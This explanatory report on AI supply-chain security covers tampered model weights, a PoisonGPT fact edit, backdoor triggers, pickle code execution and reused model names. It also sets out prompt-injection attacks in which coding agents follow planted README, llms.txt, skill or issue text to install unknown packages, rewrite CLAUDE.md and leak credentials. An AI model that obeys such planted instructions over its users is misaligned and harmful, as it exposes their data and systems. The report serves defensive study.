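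Comparing a package with its source is easiest for packages like guardrails-ai, where the extra lines were in a readable Python file. JavaScript projects often compress or combine their files during the build, so the package doesn't look like the source. To compare them, the project needs a build that gives the same output each time. Even a crude check would have flagged TanStack's packages, because each contained an extra script of about 2.3 MB. An automatic check could have rejected mistralai 2.4.6 simply because the repository had no such version.

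## Altered weights and datasets on model hosting platforms

Fernhill can check its Python package against the source code, but it has no readable source to check its weights against. If an intruder used a leaked token to replace the weights, a hospital that downloaded the new file would struggle to notice the change. Other attackers leave the real repository alone and get users to download from one that they control.

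### How a hub stores a model

A model repository on Hugging Face holds the weights, a configuration file, a description page called a model card and sometimes Python code. It uses Git, the same version-control system as Fernhill's code repository. Git keeps every version of every file, which is impractical for files of many gigabytes. Hugging Face therefore stores the large files separately and puts a small "pointer file" in the repository for each one. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer records the real file's size and hash.

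The commit hash therefore covers the weights indirectly, because it depends on the pointer, which contains the hash of the weights. Nobody can swap the weights without creating a new commit. But comparing two commits doesn't show a reviewer how the weights changed, as Hugging Face's *Stop Abusing Git for ML Data* notes, so a colleague's retraining and an intruder's small edit look alike.

Most programs request a model or dataset by its owner's name and its own name, such as "Fernhill/referral-sorter". If the program doesn't specify a version, the hub sends the newest files on the default branch, so a change committed to that branch reaches every server that downloads the files afterwards.

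### Files that run code when they load

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and the program that loads the file carries them out in order. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains which instructions are dangerous. One imports a function from the Python libraries on the computer, and another calls that function with values from the file. A pickle can't define a new function, but it can import Python's built-in function for running text as code and pass it a whole program, which then runs while the file is loading.

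The safetensors file format removes this route. Each file lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers and then stores the numbers, which a program loads by copying them into memory. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the company's widely used transformers library loads safetensors files whenever a repository has them.

Some models also need Python code that the standard library lacks, so their developers supply it alongside the weights. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run this code only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". The code then runs with the user's permissions, even if the weights are in safetensors.

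Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security firm Zafran found ways around that option in diffusers, a library for image-generation models with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. In one attack, the repository contained a file with a particular name that the check overlooked and the loader ran. In another, an attacker could change the configuration after the check had passed, during a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two download requests. Few attempts would hit the gap, but the owner of a popular repository could catch some users by briefly publishing the change and then reversing it. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

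### Weights that load safely and behave differently

Safetensors doesn't protect against altered weights, because any numbers of the right shape make a valid file. If an intruder changes Fernhill's model so that it ranks letters from one clinic last, the altered model can still be saved in safetensors. It will load without running any code, and a malware scanner won't flag it because it contains no malware.

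*PoisonGPT* describes how, in 2023, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the company Mithril Security changed the answer to one question given by GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters a single fact without retraining the model. ROME replaces one matrix of weights, W, with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. The list v is chosen to respond to the subject of the fact, and u pushes the model towards the new answer. The added term should have little effect for other subjects.

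The edited model said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from EleutherAI, the real group's name. They then ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%.

That result shows that a safety benchmark can miss an edited fact, but ToxiGen was an easy test to pass because the moon landing is outside its scope. A benchmark of historical facts might have caught the edit if it included the right question. Mithril had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a tool to prove where models come from.

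The lookalike name was the weaker part of the demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to the real account, so a victim had to mistype or misread the name. According to the AI Incident Database, the fake page also warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, though it didn't mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly said the model was malicious, so the case doesn't show that the platform could have detected the malicious model on its own.

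### The conversion bot

An altered model is more dangerous if the change appears to come from someone the owner trusts. In February 2024, the security firm HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could have used Hugging Face's bot to submit such changes. Hugging Face ran a service that converted pickle weights to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including one they didn't own, and the service would download the weights, convert them and send the owner a pull request from an official account, SFconvertbot.

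To convert a pickle file, the service first had to load it, which meant running any code inside. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes submitting a model that contained a harmless program. The program ran in the same isolated environment that held the bot's access token. The researchers confirmed that it could also contact an outside server, so an attacker could have sent themselves the token and used it to propose changes to any repository on the platform in the bot's name.

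The researchers did not take the token, but they built a copy resembling the service to test whether an attacker could stay in the real one. When they replaced a function in the copy, the replacement remained after they refreshed the page. They concluded that an attacker could have altered the real service to tamper with every model it converted from then on. This conclusion is less certain than the access to the token because they tested persistence only on their copy.

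Owners had little reason to question the bot. It had made 42,657 contributions by then, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. One accepted pull request was for a Google image model with more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but a reviewer would have struggled to spot any because a conversion replaces one unreadable file with another.

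Almost a year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had listed the tool for converting PyTorch files as vulnerable to code execution. HiddenLayer traced the service's script to the safetensors project, so the service probably used the same code that the audit had flagged. HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing but did not report what the company changed.

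### Abandoned and duplicated names

Someone who types the right name can also get the wrong model. Suppose Fernhill merges with a larger laboratory, moves its models to that laboratory's account and deletes its own. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the hospitals' programs keep working without being edited. But anyone can now register the old account name. If a stranger does so and uploads a model called "referral-sorter", the redirect stops and the hospitals' programs receive the stranger's model.

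Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this as "model namespace reuse" in September 2025. If the original owner deletes the account without moving the models, requests fail until someone takes the name, and developers may notice the interruption. After a transfer, requests continue without interruption.

Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the model through the service, they gained access to the environment that ran it. On Google's service, this was a container with limited access to the rest of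 the cloud. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the deployed endpoint, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's account. The researchers later removed the hidden code.

Unit 42 also found models with reusable names on Kaggle, Google's data science platform, and references to such names in thousands of open-source repositories. Some of these references were in example notebooks, documentation and default settings, where developers may forget to look for dependencies.

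Google began daily scans for models with missing owners after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 reported no equivalent fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face and wrote that the risk remained. A daily scan could also miss an attacker who takes an account name shortly after its owner gives it up, because a check for missing owners would presumably pass the model once the account exists again.

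In December 2022, PyTorch had a related problem with a software package, through what is called dependency confusion. Its nightly builds, which are test versions published every day, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept in its own registry. Nobody had claimed that name on PyPI until someone uploaded a package under it. According to PyTorch, the usual Python installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the nightly build on Linux received that package instead of PyTorch's.

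The false package was available from 25 to 30 December. It collected system details, private SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. Its code ran only when a program imported it, which PyTorch did not do by default, so not everyone who installed it lost data. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports that the package's creator claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, but nobody had verified this.

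PyTorch renamed its dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder under the new name on PyPI so nobody else could take it. The stable releases were not affected.

### What attackers have done on model hubs

Mithril, HiddenLayer and Unit 42 all demonstrated what an attacker could do. The attacks reported on Hugging Face in 2026 mostly used people's interest in a model to spread ordinary malware.

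In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. Its instructions had users run a script that appeared to load a model while downloading a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets on Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it became Hugging Face's top trending repository, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository, but HiddenLayer found nearly identical scripts in six others that another account had uploaded on 24 April.

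In November 2026 a researcher named Düzgün found malware inside model files in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. Someone had added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that software running the model never reads. According to *Downloaded neural networks offer to run a trojan* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, the attacker also altered the chat template, a pattern stored in the same file that arranges a user's message and any standing instructions into the form the model expects. The new template instructed the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract the hidden program and start it.

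HeadTopics' *Malware reported in "uncensored models" distributed on Hugging Face*, a Japanese news item, dates the attacker's first model to 14 November and the second to 16 November. Both already contained the program, but nothing triggered it until the attacker changed the templates on 26 November. Someone who tested either model before then would have found nothing wrong with its replies, and could have received the dangerous version by downloading it again after the change.

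HeadTopics reports that the malware runs once an application reads the new template, but iXBT reports that the user still had to run the command that appeared in the reply. iXBT's version is more convincing, because the template it describes affects only the text that the model produces. Düzgün found three more repositories whose templates tried to make AI agents download and run a script themselves.

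Neither attack needed altered weights, and switching from pickle to safetensors would not have stopped either one. Some reports about the hub don't involve a model. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*, for example, describes criminals using the site to store files for a fake antivirus app.

There is no publicly known case of an attacker altering the weights in a trusted repository. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, although it was still assessing other effects. The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but people have little reason to investigate an edited model that works normally. Even less is known about datasets, since malware scans don't look for wrong labels. Profit may partly explain the lack of cases,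 since the known attackers wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, which they could steal without learning how to edit a model.

### How many malicious files there are, and how well scanners find them

Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. The survey probably didn't cover every kind of attack. The tool Düzgün released checks GGUF files for hidden programs and suspicious templates. If the survey used the same checks, it would have missed malicious pickles and scripts such as the one in the fake OpenAI repository.

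Earlier counts are much higher because they include models that were flagged without proof that anyone meant harm. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the security company JFrog flagged around 100 models in a 2024 search for known exploits. About a fifth of them could open a connection that let an outsider control the user's device. Some may have been other researchers' experiments. Nguyen, Le and Babar started from a far larger set of flagged models, which doesn't prove intent to harm either.

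According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file at each commit. Ordinary antivirus software doesn't recognise attacks through pickle, so Hugging Face added a scan that reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. The company warns that the scan isn't foolproof and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it can.

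Scanners can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* describes three previously unknown flaws in the leading open-source pickle scanner. JFrog also claims that the hub's scanning produces many false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also says that code inside a weights file is not always malicious. If warnings are often false, developers have a reason to ignore them.

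Hugging Face could end the problem by banning pickle, but it still supports the format so that developers can use the tools they prefer. It calls this a burden on its engineering and security teams. It labels risky files, promotes safetensors and isolates the parts of its own systems that handle models.

### Choosing and fixing the version

Fernhill can tell hospitals to load its model by commit hash, just as it pins its build tools. The hash fixes the weights, the configuration and any code in the repository. If an intruder later changes the default branch, hospitals that use the hash still get the old files. If a stranger takes over Fernhill's abandoned account name, the new repository won't contain that commit unless the stranger has copied the original history, and then the hash still leads to the original files.

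| Case | Would safetensors have helped? | Would loading by commit hash have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | No, the harm was in the weights | No, if the user took the hash from the fake repository |
| Conversion bot | No, an attacker could have proposed altered safetensors files | Yes, until the user moved to the altered version |
| Reused model names | Only against code in a pickle file | Yes, if the user had recorded the hash earlier |
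| Fake OpenAI repository | No, the user ran a separate script | No, the first version was malicious |
| GGUF models of November 2026 | No, the attack used the chat template | Only against the template change, for earlier users |

A laboratory or hospital can go further and keep its own copy of a model, called an internal mirror. Unit 42 recommends this for sensitive systems, once the model has been scanned and checked. The organization's servers then load the approved copy and never contact the public hub, so a renamed account or a changed branch can't affect them. Someone has to bring in updates by hand, and a bad model that passes the first check stays in the mirror.

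Software may also skip security checks on local copies of models. One of the diffusers flaws bypassed the check for custom code when a user loaded the model from a local folder. Similarly, the transformers library could run text-generation code from a local model folder without the user's agreement until the change described in Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*. A hospital that copies a repository therefore needs to leave out or inspect any code in it.

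For older models that exist only as pickles, a loader can refuse every function not on an approved list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that does this. An approved list is safer than a list of known threats because it also blocks dangerous functions that nobody has thought of yet.

Owners can prevent the reuse of their names without waiting for the hub to act. After the merger, Fernhill could keep its old Hugging Face account, even if it is empty, so that nobody else can register the name. It could also claim the names of its internal packages on PyPI. Neither step would stop someone from registering a lookalike name, since there are too many possible misspellings for Fernhill to register them all.

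### Reviewing changes to weights

People can't detect a change to a model's weights by reading them, but they can use a program to compare two versions. This works best when they know what should have changed. Converting a file to safetensors should leave the weights' values the same, so an owner who received a pull request from the conversion bot could have loaded both versions on an isolated machine and checked that they matched. This comparison would have revealed even a single altered matrix, such as the one in PoisonGPT.

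The comparison is much less useful after Fernhill retrains its model, because a large share of the weights may change and an intruder's edit would be hard to tell from the rest. Fernhill then has to rely on controlling who can upload, and should require a second employee to confirm that the new file came from the expected training run.

### Why a hidden trigger can pass behavioural tests

A hospital that can't inspect the weights can still test the model's answers before using the model. This should catch a change that makes the model generally worse or affects many ordinary letters. A backdoor is harder to find because only a test that includes the trigger will expose it. Verma and Patel write in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that code review and static analysis, which examines software without running it, can also hardly detect such triggers, because the behaviour is spread through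 the weights as a statistical pattern.

Suppose the trigger is a phrase that appears in one letter in a million, and the hospital tests the model on 10,000 letters. The chance that at least one test letter contains the phrase is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Even if one does, a single wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. An attacker can also choose a phrase that never appears in real letters and add it to a letter when they want to use the backdoor.

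Testers can improve their chances of detecting an altered model by thinking about what an attacker would want. They could give the model the same letter many times, changing only the clinic, the patient's age or the name of a drug, and look for rankings that change without a medical reason. This would probably expose a model altered to disadvantage one clinic, but not one altered to respond to an arbitrary code word.

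Fernhill can more easily detect changes made after it published the model. If it kept the hash of the original weights somewhere an intruder couldn't reach, it can compare that hash with the hash of the file now on the hub. The comparison will reveal any alteration, whatever trigger the intruder chose.

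## Documentation builds, documentation sites and the instructions they publish

Pinning a model to a commit hash won't protect a hospital that copies the hash from Fernhill's documentation site after an attacker has changed the page. The pipeline also has to run a lot of code to build the site, and coding assistants increasingly read the pages and carry out the instructions themselves.

### How a documentation build runs code

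Fernhill uses Sphinx, a common documentation generator for Python projects. One build goes like this:

1. The workflow downloads the repository and installs Sphinx, its extensions and Fernhill's own package. Some packages run a set-up script during installation.
2. Sphinx runs a configuration file called conf.py. According to Sphinx's documentation, this file is Python code, so it can do anything a Python program can.
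3. Sphinx loads the extensions that conf.py names. One of them imports Fernhill's package to collect the comments that explain each function, and importing a package runs code in it.
4. Another extension runs the code in a tutorial notebook, a document that mixes text and code, so that the page shows real output. The tutorial downloads Fernhill's model and sorts three sample letters.
5. The workflow uploads the finished pages to the site.

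An attacker who can change conf.py, an extension, the package or the notebook can therefore run code on the build machine. *Securing Build Processes*, an undated post from Read the Docs, a service that builds and hosts documentation, names set-up scripts, dependencies and conf.py as the places where the service's builds execute code. Read the Docs was working on an extension that reads a package's source without importing it, which would avoid executing set-up scripts and dependencies. It also planned to move Sphinx's settings into a format that can't run code, but Sphinx still executes conf.py.

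Text alone can also cause harm, because Docutils, the library that Sphinx uses to read source text, lets a page insert other files and raw web code. A contributor could use file insertion to copy a file from the build machine into a public page. The library's security advice for untrusted text is to switch off both features and prevent untrusted users from editing the configuration that controls them. This advice offers Fernhill little protection against a pull request, because the sender can also edit conf.py.

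### What the build shares with the release pipeline

Suppose Fernhill builds its site on GitHub Actions whenever the main branch changes. The job may have access to several things the release also depends on.

| What the job can use | Why the documentation needs it | What an attacker's code could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the repository | To save the finished pages on a branch that GitHub serves as a website | Change code, move tags or replace release files |
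| The main branch's build cache | To avoid downloading the same tools each time | Leave altered tools for the release workflow |
| A Hugging Face token | To run the tutorial on an unreleased model | Copy the weights, or replace them if the token can write |
| A key for the documentation host | To upload the pages | Change the installation instructions |

An attacker could get code into this job through a merged pull request or a compromised extension. Reviewers may read documentation changes less closely than code changes, which is perhaps why the wfx-loot attacker disguised pull requests as documentation edits.

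In November 2025, a self-spreading program infected many npm packages, including some used by documentation tools. Mintlify, a company that hosts documentation, reports that its command-line tool accepted any compatible newer version of certain packages, so new installations of the tool on 24 November downloaded two malicious versions. Its hosted services were unaffected because their lock files fixed exact versions. Plushcap's *Impact of SHA1-Hulud*, a summary of Mintlify's post, says the company released a safe version of the tool within six hours.

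Fernhill can pin its Sphinx extensions in the same way, and build and upload the documentation in separate jobs, as with its releases. The build job needs no secrets, write access or cache that a release will use, and the upload job needs permission only to change the website. The tutorial can use the public model, which needs no token.

This arrangement protects the release, but not the text of the site. A malicious extension can still replace a package name during the build, and the upload job will publish the altered page. Fernhill could catch this by searching the finished pages, rather than their source, for installation instructions it doesn't recognise.

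### Previews of pull requests

Many projects publish a temporary copy of the site for each pull request so that reviewers can see how the changed pages look. To produce this copy, a build machine has to run the contributor's version of conf.py before anyone has approved the changes to it.

According to Read the Docs' *Pull request previews*, anyone who can open a pull request can trigger a build if the project has enabled previews. To limit the risk, Read the Docs gives these builds only the environment variables (stored settings, which may include passwords) that the project has marked "Public". It also serves previews from a different domain, so a script on a preview page doesn't run as part of the project's real site.

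Private variables are protected only until someone merges the change. According to Read the Docs' *Environment variable overview*, an ordinary build exposes a project's own variables to every command except those in the step that downloads the code. If a reviewer at Fernhill looks only at the preview and misses three new lines in conf.py, the next build after the merge will run those lines with access to the private variables.

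Read the Docs' *How to configure pull request builds* explains that when a public repository's previews are private, a malicious preview page can use the reader's login session to request data the reader is allowed to see. Fernhill should therefore keep its previews public, or use private ones only where it trusts everyone who can open a pull request.

A project that builds previews on GitHub Actions has to set up this separation itself. A fork's build has no secrets, so it can't upload the preview. Switching to `pull_request_target` to give it secrets creates a pwn request.

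### A package name that language models invented

Installation instructions can mislead readers even if nobody has attacked the site. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, describes an experiment by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, who published his results in March 2024. Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several language models and recorded which non-existent packages they recommended and whether they repeated them. One repeated name was "huggingface-cli". Hugging Face makes a tool with that name, but it is part of the huggingface_hub package, and nobody had registered huggingface-cli on PyPI.

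Lanyado registered the name and uploaded a harmless package. Willison reports 30,000 downloads in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. He considered the 30,000 downloads genuine.

It is less certain that language models caused those downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that they could also have come from bad advice on message boards or from users' own mistakes. Someone who knows the tool's name could easily guess that the package has the same name.

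According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the installation instructions for Alibaba's GraphTranslator project included Lanyado's package by February 2024. The project later corrected the instructions. If the package had contained malware, anyone who followed them before the correction would have installed it, even if they had never used a language model. Models may also train on such pages and repeat the mistake.

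Fernhill can keep a list of packages that its documentation may recommend and reject any page that names a package not on it. Before adding a package, someone has to check who owns it. Checking only whether it exists would not have been enough for huggingface-cli, which existed once Lanyado registered it.

### One documentation host for many companies

A company that pays a specialist to host its documentation depends on that host's security. In late 2025, a group of young researchers found serious flaws in Mintlify's platform. One of them, a 16-year-old student named Daniel, described the work in *How we pwned X (Twitter), Vercel, Cursor, Discord, and hundreds of companies* (hackermondev, 2025). Of the four companies in the title, Cursor is the clearest example of an AI firm, since it makes a code editor built around language models.

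GCVE's *CVE-2025-67842* (2025) describes a flaw that made Mintlify serve any customer's images and other files through any other customer's documentation site. If Fernhill had used Mintlify, an attacker could have opened an account, uploaded a file containing a script, and sent a hospital's developer a link to it at Fernhill's address. The developer's browser would have run the script as part of Fernhill's site. The script could have displayed a false installation page, or used the developer's account if Fernhill handled logins on the same domain.

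That attack works only on people who open the link. Another flaw let the researchers run their own code on the platform, whose pages can contain JavaScript as well as text.

According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-67846* (2025), an attacker could work out the address of an earlier deployment and load a version that still had a flaw Mintlify had since fixed. A host therefore has to take old versions offline as well as fix the current one.

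Mintlify says it patched the flaws, contacted affected customers in November and found no evidence of exploitation after auditing its systems. The flaws gave outsiders a way to reach the documentation of many companies through one host, but there is no sign that anyone changed Cursor's instructions or harmed its users.

Fernhill can reduce its dependence on a host by keeping documentation on a domain that handles no logins and by also listing the correct package name and model hash in its code repository. It can also compare the live pages with the ones it built, which would reveal a page an attacker changed for everyone, but not a false page that appears only through a special link.

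### Coding assistants that follow documentation

A coding assistant is a program in which a language model can read files, edit code and often run commands. If a developer at a hospital asks one to add Fernhill's model to a system, the assistant might find the documentation and install the package without the developer seeing the page.

Some sites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short guide to the site's pages. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. Many site owners have therefore probably never read their own file.

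Researcher Alon Hertz and colleagues looked for mistakes in these files that an attacker could exploit. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, they checked 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology firms and other big companies. They found 8,265 files. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, named packages or domains that nobody had registered. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, counts 227 installation commands in those 120 files.

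The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when they ran. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that the first response came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour and that a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

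This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the agents were working for real companies and nobody had asked them to read a planted page. But it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing.

### Poisoned README files

Several research teams have measured how often agents follow instructions that an attacker has planted. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 real README files, the introductory pages of code repositories, and added a set-up step that sent a private file to an outside server. They had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 follow the files. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the machine, which happened in up to 85% of trials.

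With no links to follow, the agent obeyed instructions to copy the private file to another server in six of seven trials, but obeyed instructions to email it in only one of seven. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky without learning the same caution about file transfers.

Links to other pages helped the attacker at first. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports a success rate of about 91% when the instruction was two links away from the README. Kao and colleagues suggest letting agents follow only one level of links. Their results give little support for this limit, because most attacks that used file transfers or uploads succeeded with one link or none.

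Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already an old model when they published. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested newer agents with malicious configuration and test files instead of documentation. When the researchers asked Codex to run a project's tests, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of trials with GPT-5.4 and 45% with GPT-5.5. It succeeded in 12.5% of trials against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.4 ran in another program, OpenCode, the rate was 11.8%. The program around a model can therefore greatly affect how often an attack succeeds, and a result for one agent doesn't transfer to another that uses the same model.

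*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tested "skills", sets of instructions and examples that developers add to an agent. At least some of the planted code ran in each of the eight combinations of agent and model. Claude Code resisted best. Only one of 1,070 samples ran with all three models tested in it. That sample was nine lines long and looked like ordinary settings.

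An attacker may not need to put any suspicious text in the repository. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code that Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated. The README gave normal set-up steps, which included installing a package designed to fail on first use. The package's error message gave another command as the fix. The agent ran it, as a person following the steps might, and the command fetched instructions from the attacker's internet records and gave the attacker control of the developer's computer.

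### Documentation services for assistants

Some services collect documentation for many libraries and send it directly to assistants. The assistant then doesn't need to search the web, but a single service can pass an attacker's text to the users of many projects.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes a flaw in Context7, an Upstash service that supplies documentation to AI assistants and whose software has more than eight million npm downloads. Library owners could add custom instructions for assistants, which Context7 sent unfiltered with the documentation. Researchers at Noma Security showed that a routine request for documentation could make an assistant send out credentials from a project's settings files and then delete files on the developer's computer. They reported the flaw on 18 February 2026, and Upstash fixed it on 23 February.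 There was no evidence of real attacks. VulnCheck rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.4 out of 10.

The following month Mickey Shmueli tested Context Hub, an open-source service that the AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced. Anyone can propose a document through a pull request. LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes how Shmueli wrote two false guides for connecting an application to the payment company Stripe and the banking service Plaid. In each, he recommended a nonexistent package and asked the agent to make it a permanent requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads in every session.

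Shmueli ran the test 240 times with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model. The smallest, Haiku, added the false package to the project's code every time and never warned the user. Sonnet added it in 53% of the Plaid runs and 35% of the Stripe runs, sometimes after warning that it looked suspicious. The largest, Opus, never added it to the code, but it changed CLAUDE.md in 38% of the Stripe runs. A developer who commits that file passes the false requirement on to colleagues and their AI assistants.

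These figures probably overstate the danger in normal use. Shmueli instructed the agents to always consult Context Hub and follow its set-up steps. He served the guides from his own computer, so he didn't test whether the project's reviewers would have accepted them. The agents wrote down the package name but didn't install anything. Shmueli also develops a competing product.

| Study | What counted as success | Agent or model | Success rate |
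|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues | Private data left the machine | Agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Up to 85% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, running tests | The planted attack worked | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, running tests | The planted attack worked | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% |
| LAP Blog | The agent wrote the false package into the code | Haiku | 100% |
| LAP Blog | The agent wrote the false package into the code | Sonnet | 35–53% |
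| LAP Blog | The agent wrote the false package into the code | Opus | 0% |

### How often attackers have done this

Real attacks through documentation appear to be much rarer than the experiments might suggest. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched the README files of the two million most popular GitHub repositories for hidden text aimed at AI systems and found attacks in four, or one in 500,000. Two of the four were renamed copies of the others, so there were two different attacks.

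One was in the AI project LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Its hidden text told coding agents to download everything, start the software and train the model without asking the user to confirm. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack because it removes the user's chance to object, although the project may have only wanted to automate its set-up. The other, which its project's lead developer had added, told language models to buy a cryptocurrency token.

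The search covered only text that GitHub hides from human readers. It would have missed the visible set-up steps that Kao and colleagues and Mozilla used, so the true number of attacks could be higher. Common Crawl also found prompt injections in a few llms.txt files, but their presence doesn't prove that any agent obeyed them.

For now, attackers seem to have more success with instructions aimed at people. In May 2026, the attackers behind the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face got malware onto computers by asking users to run a script.

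### Treating fetched documentation as untrusted

A hospital can't rely on people or scanners to find a planted instruction. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people to review three README files each and make the text clearer, and none identified the malicious step. People looking for attacks might do better. Help Net Security reports that, in the same study, rule-based scanners often raised false alarms about normal README files, which are full of commands and file paths, while AI-based scanners missed instructions on linked pages.

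Removing hidden comments before an assistant reads a page is an easy but partial defense, and it doesn't help against instructions in plain view. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text for AI systems in the READMEs of 107 repositories, and in 105 of them the text was in such comments.

Limiting what the assistant can do is more dependable. In one test by Kao and colleagues, the OpenDevin agent found the private file and tried to send it, but its isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic. A hospital could run its assistant in a similar environment that contains no passwords or patient data and allows connections only to the package registry and a few other services.

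The assistant could still install a malicious package from that registry, so adding a new dependency should require a person's approval. A three-day waiting period would also have blocked the packages that agents installed within an hour of Hertz's team registering them, though an attacker could register a name and wait. Changes to CLAUDE.md and similar files need the same review as code, because they affect every later session.

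Asking a person to approve a command helps only if they can see what it will do. In Mozilla's demonstration, the command looked harmless and the dangerous part arrived after it started running. The 0DIN team therefore recommends that assistants show everything a command will run, including anything it downloads, and that developers treat set-up instructions from unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code.

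## AI agents in build pipelines, as targets and as attackers

Fernhill could also run an AI agent in its own pipeline, where it would read text from strangers. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an "issue", a bug report or request, on a public repository. A team of five might want a language model to read each new issue, label it and draft a reply. Other projects use agents to review pull requests or repair failed builds. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, count more than 10,000 public workflows that use one such tool, Anthropic's Claude Code action.

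### How an ordinary sentence becomes a command

At Fernhill, a new issue would start a workflow that puts the issue's title and text into a prompt, after the staff's instructions. The model answers with text or with a request to use a tool, such as running a command or editing the issue. The agent program carries out any such request with the job's permissions. The model receives the instructions and the issue as one text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. If a stranger writes in an issue that sorting issues requires a helper program, the model may output a request to install it.

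Script injection depends on special punctuation, so a project can prevent it by passing a stranger's text as a variable. In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 study published by the security firm Aikido, Daelman points out that variables don't prevent prompt injection, because the model still reads what they contain. Filtering out special characters doesn't help either, since the attacker can write in plain English.

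Aikido tested this on a private copy of Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a program for using Google's Gemini models from the command line. The project already passed the issue's title and text as variables, but the job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. The agent could run only four kinds of command, but one of them edited issues. When Aikido submitted a bug report with extra instructions, the model copied the credentials into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them on the real repository. Aikido used test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido reporting it.

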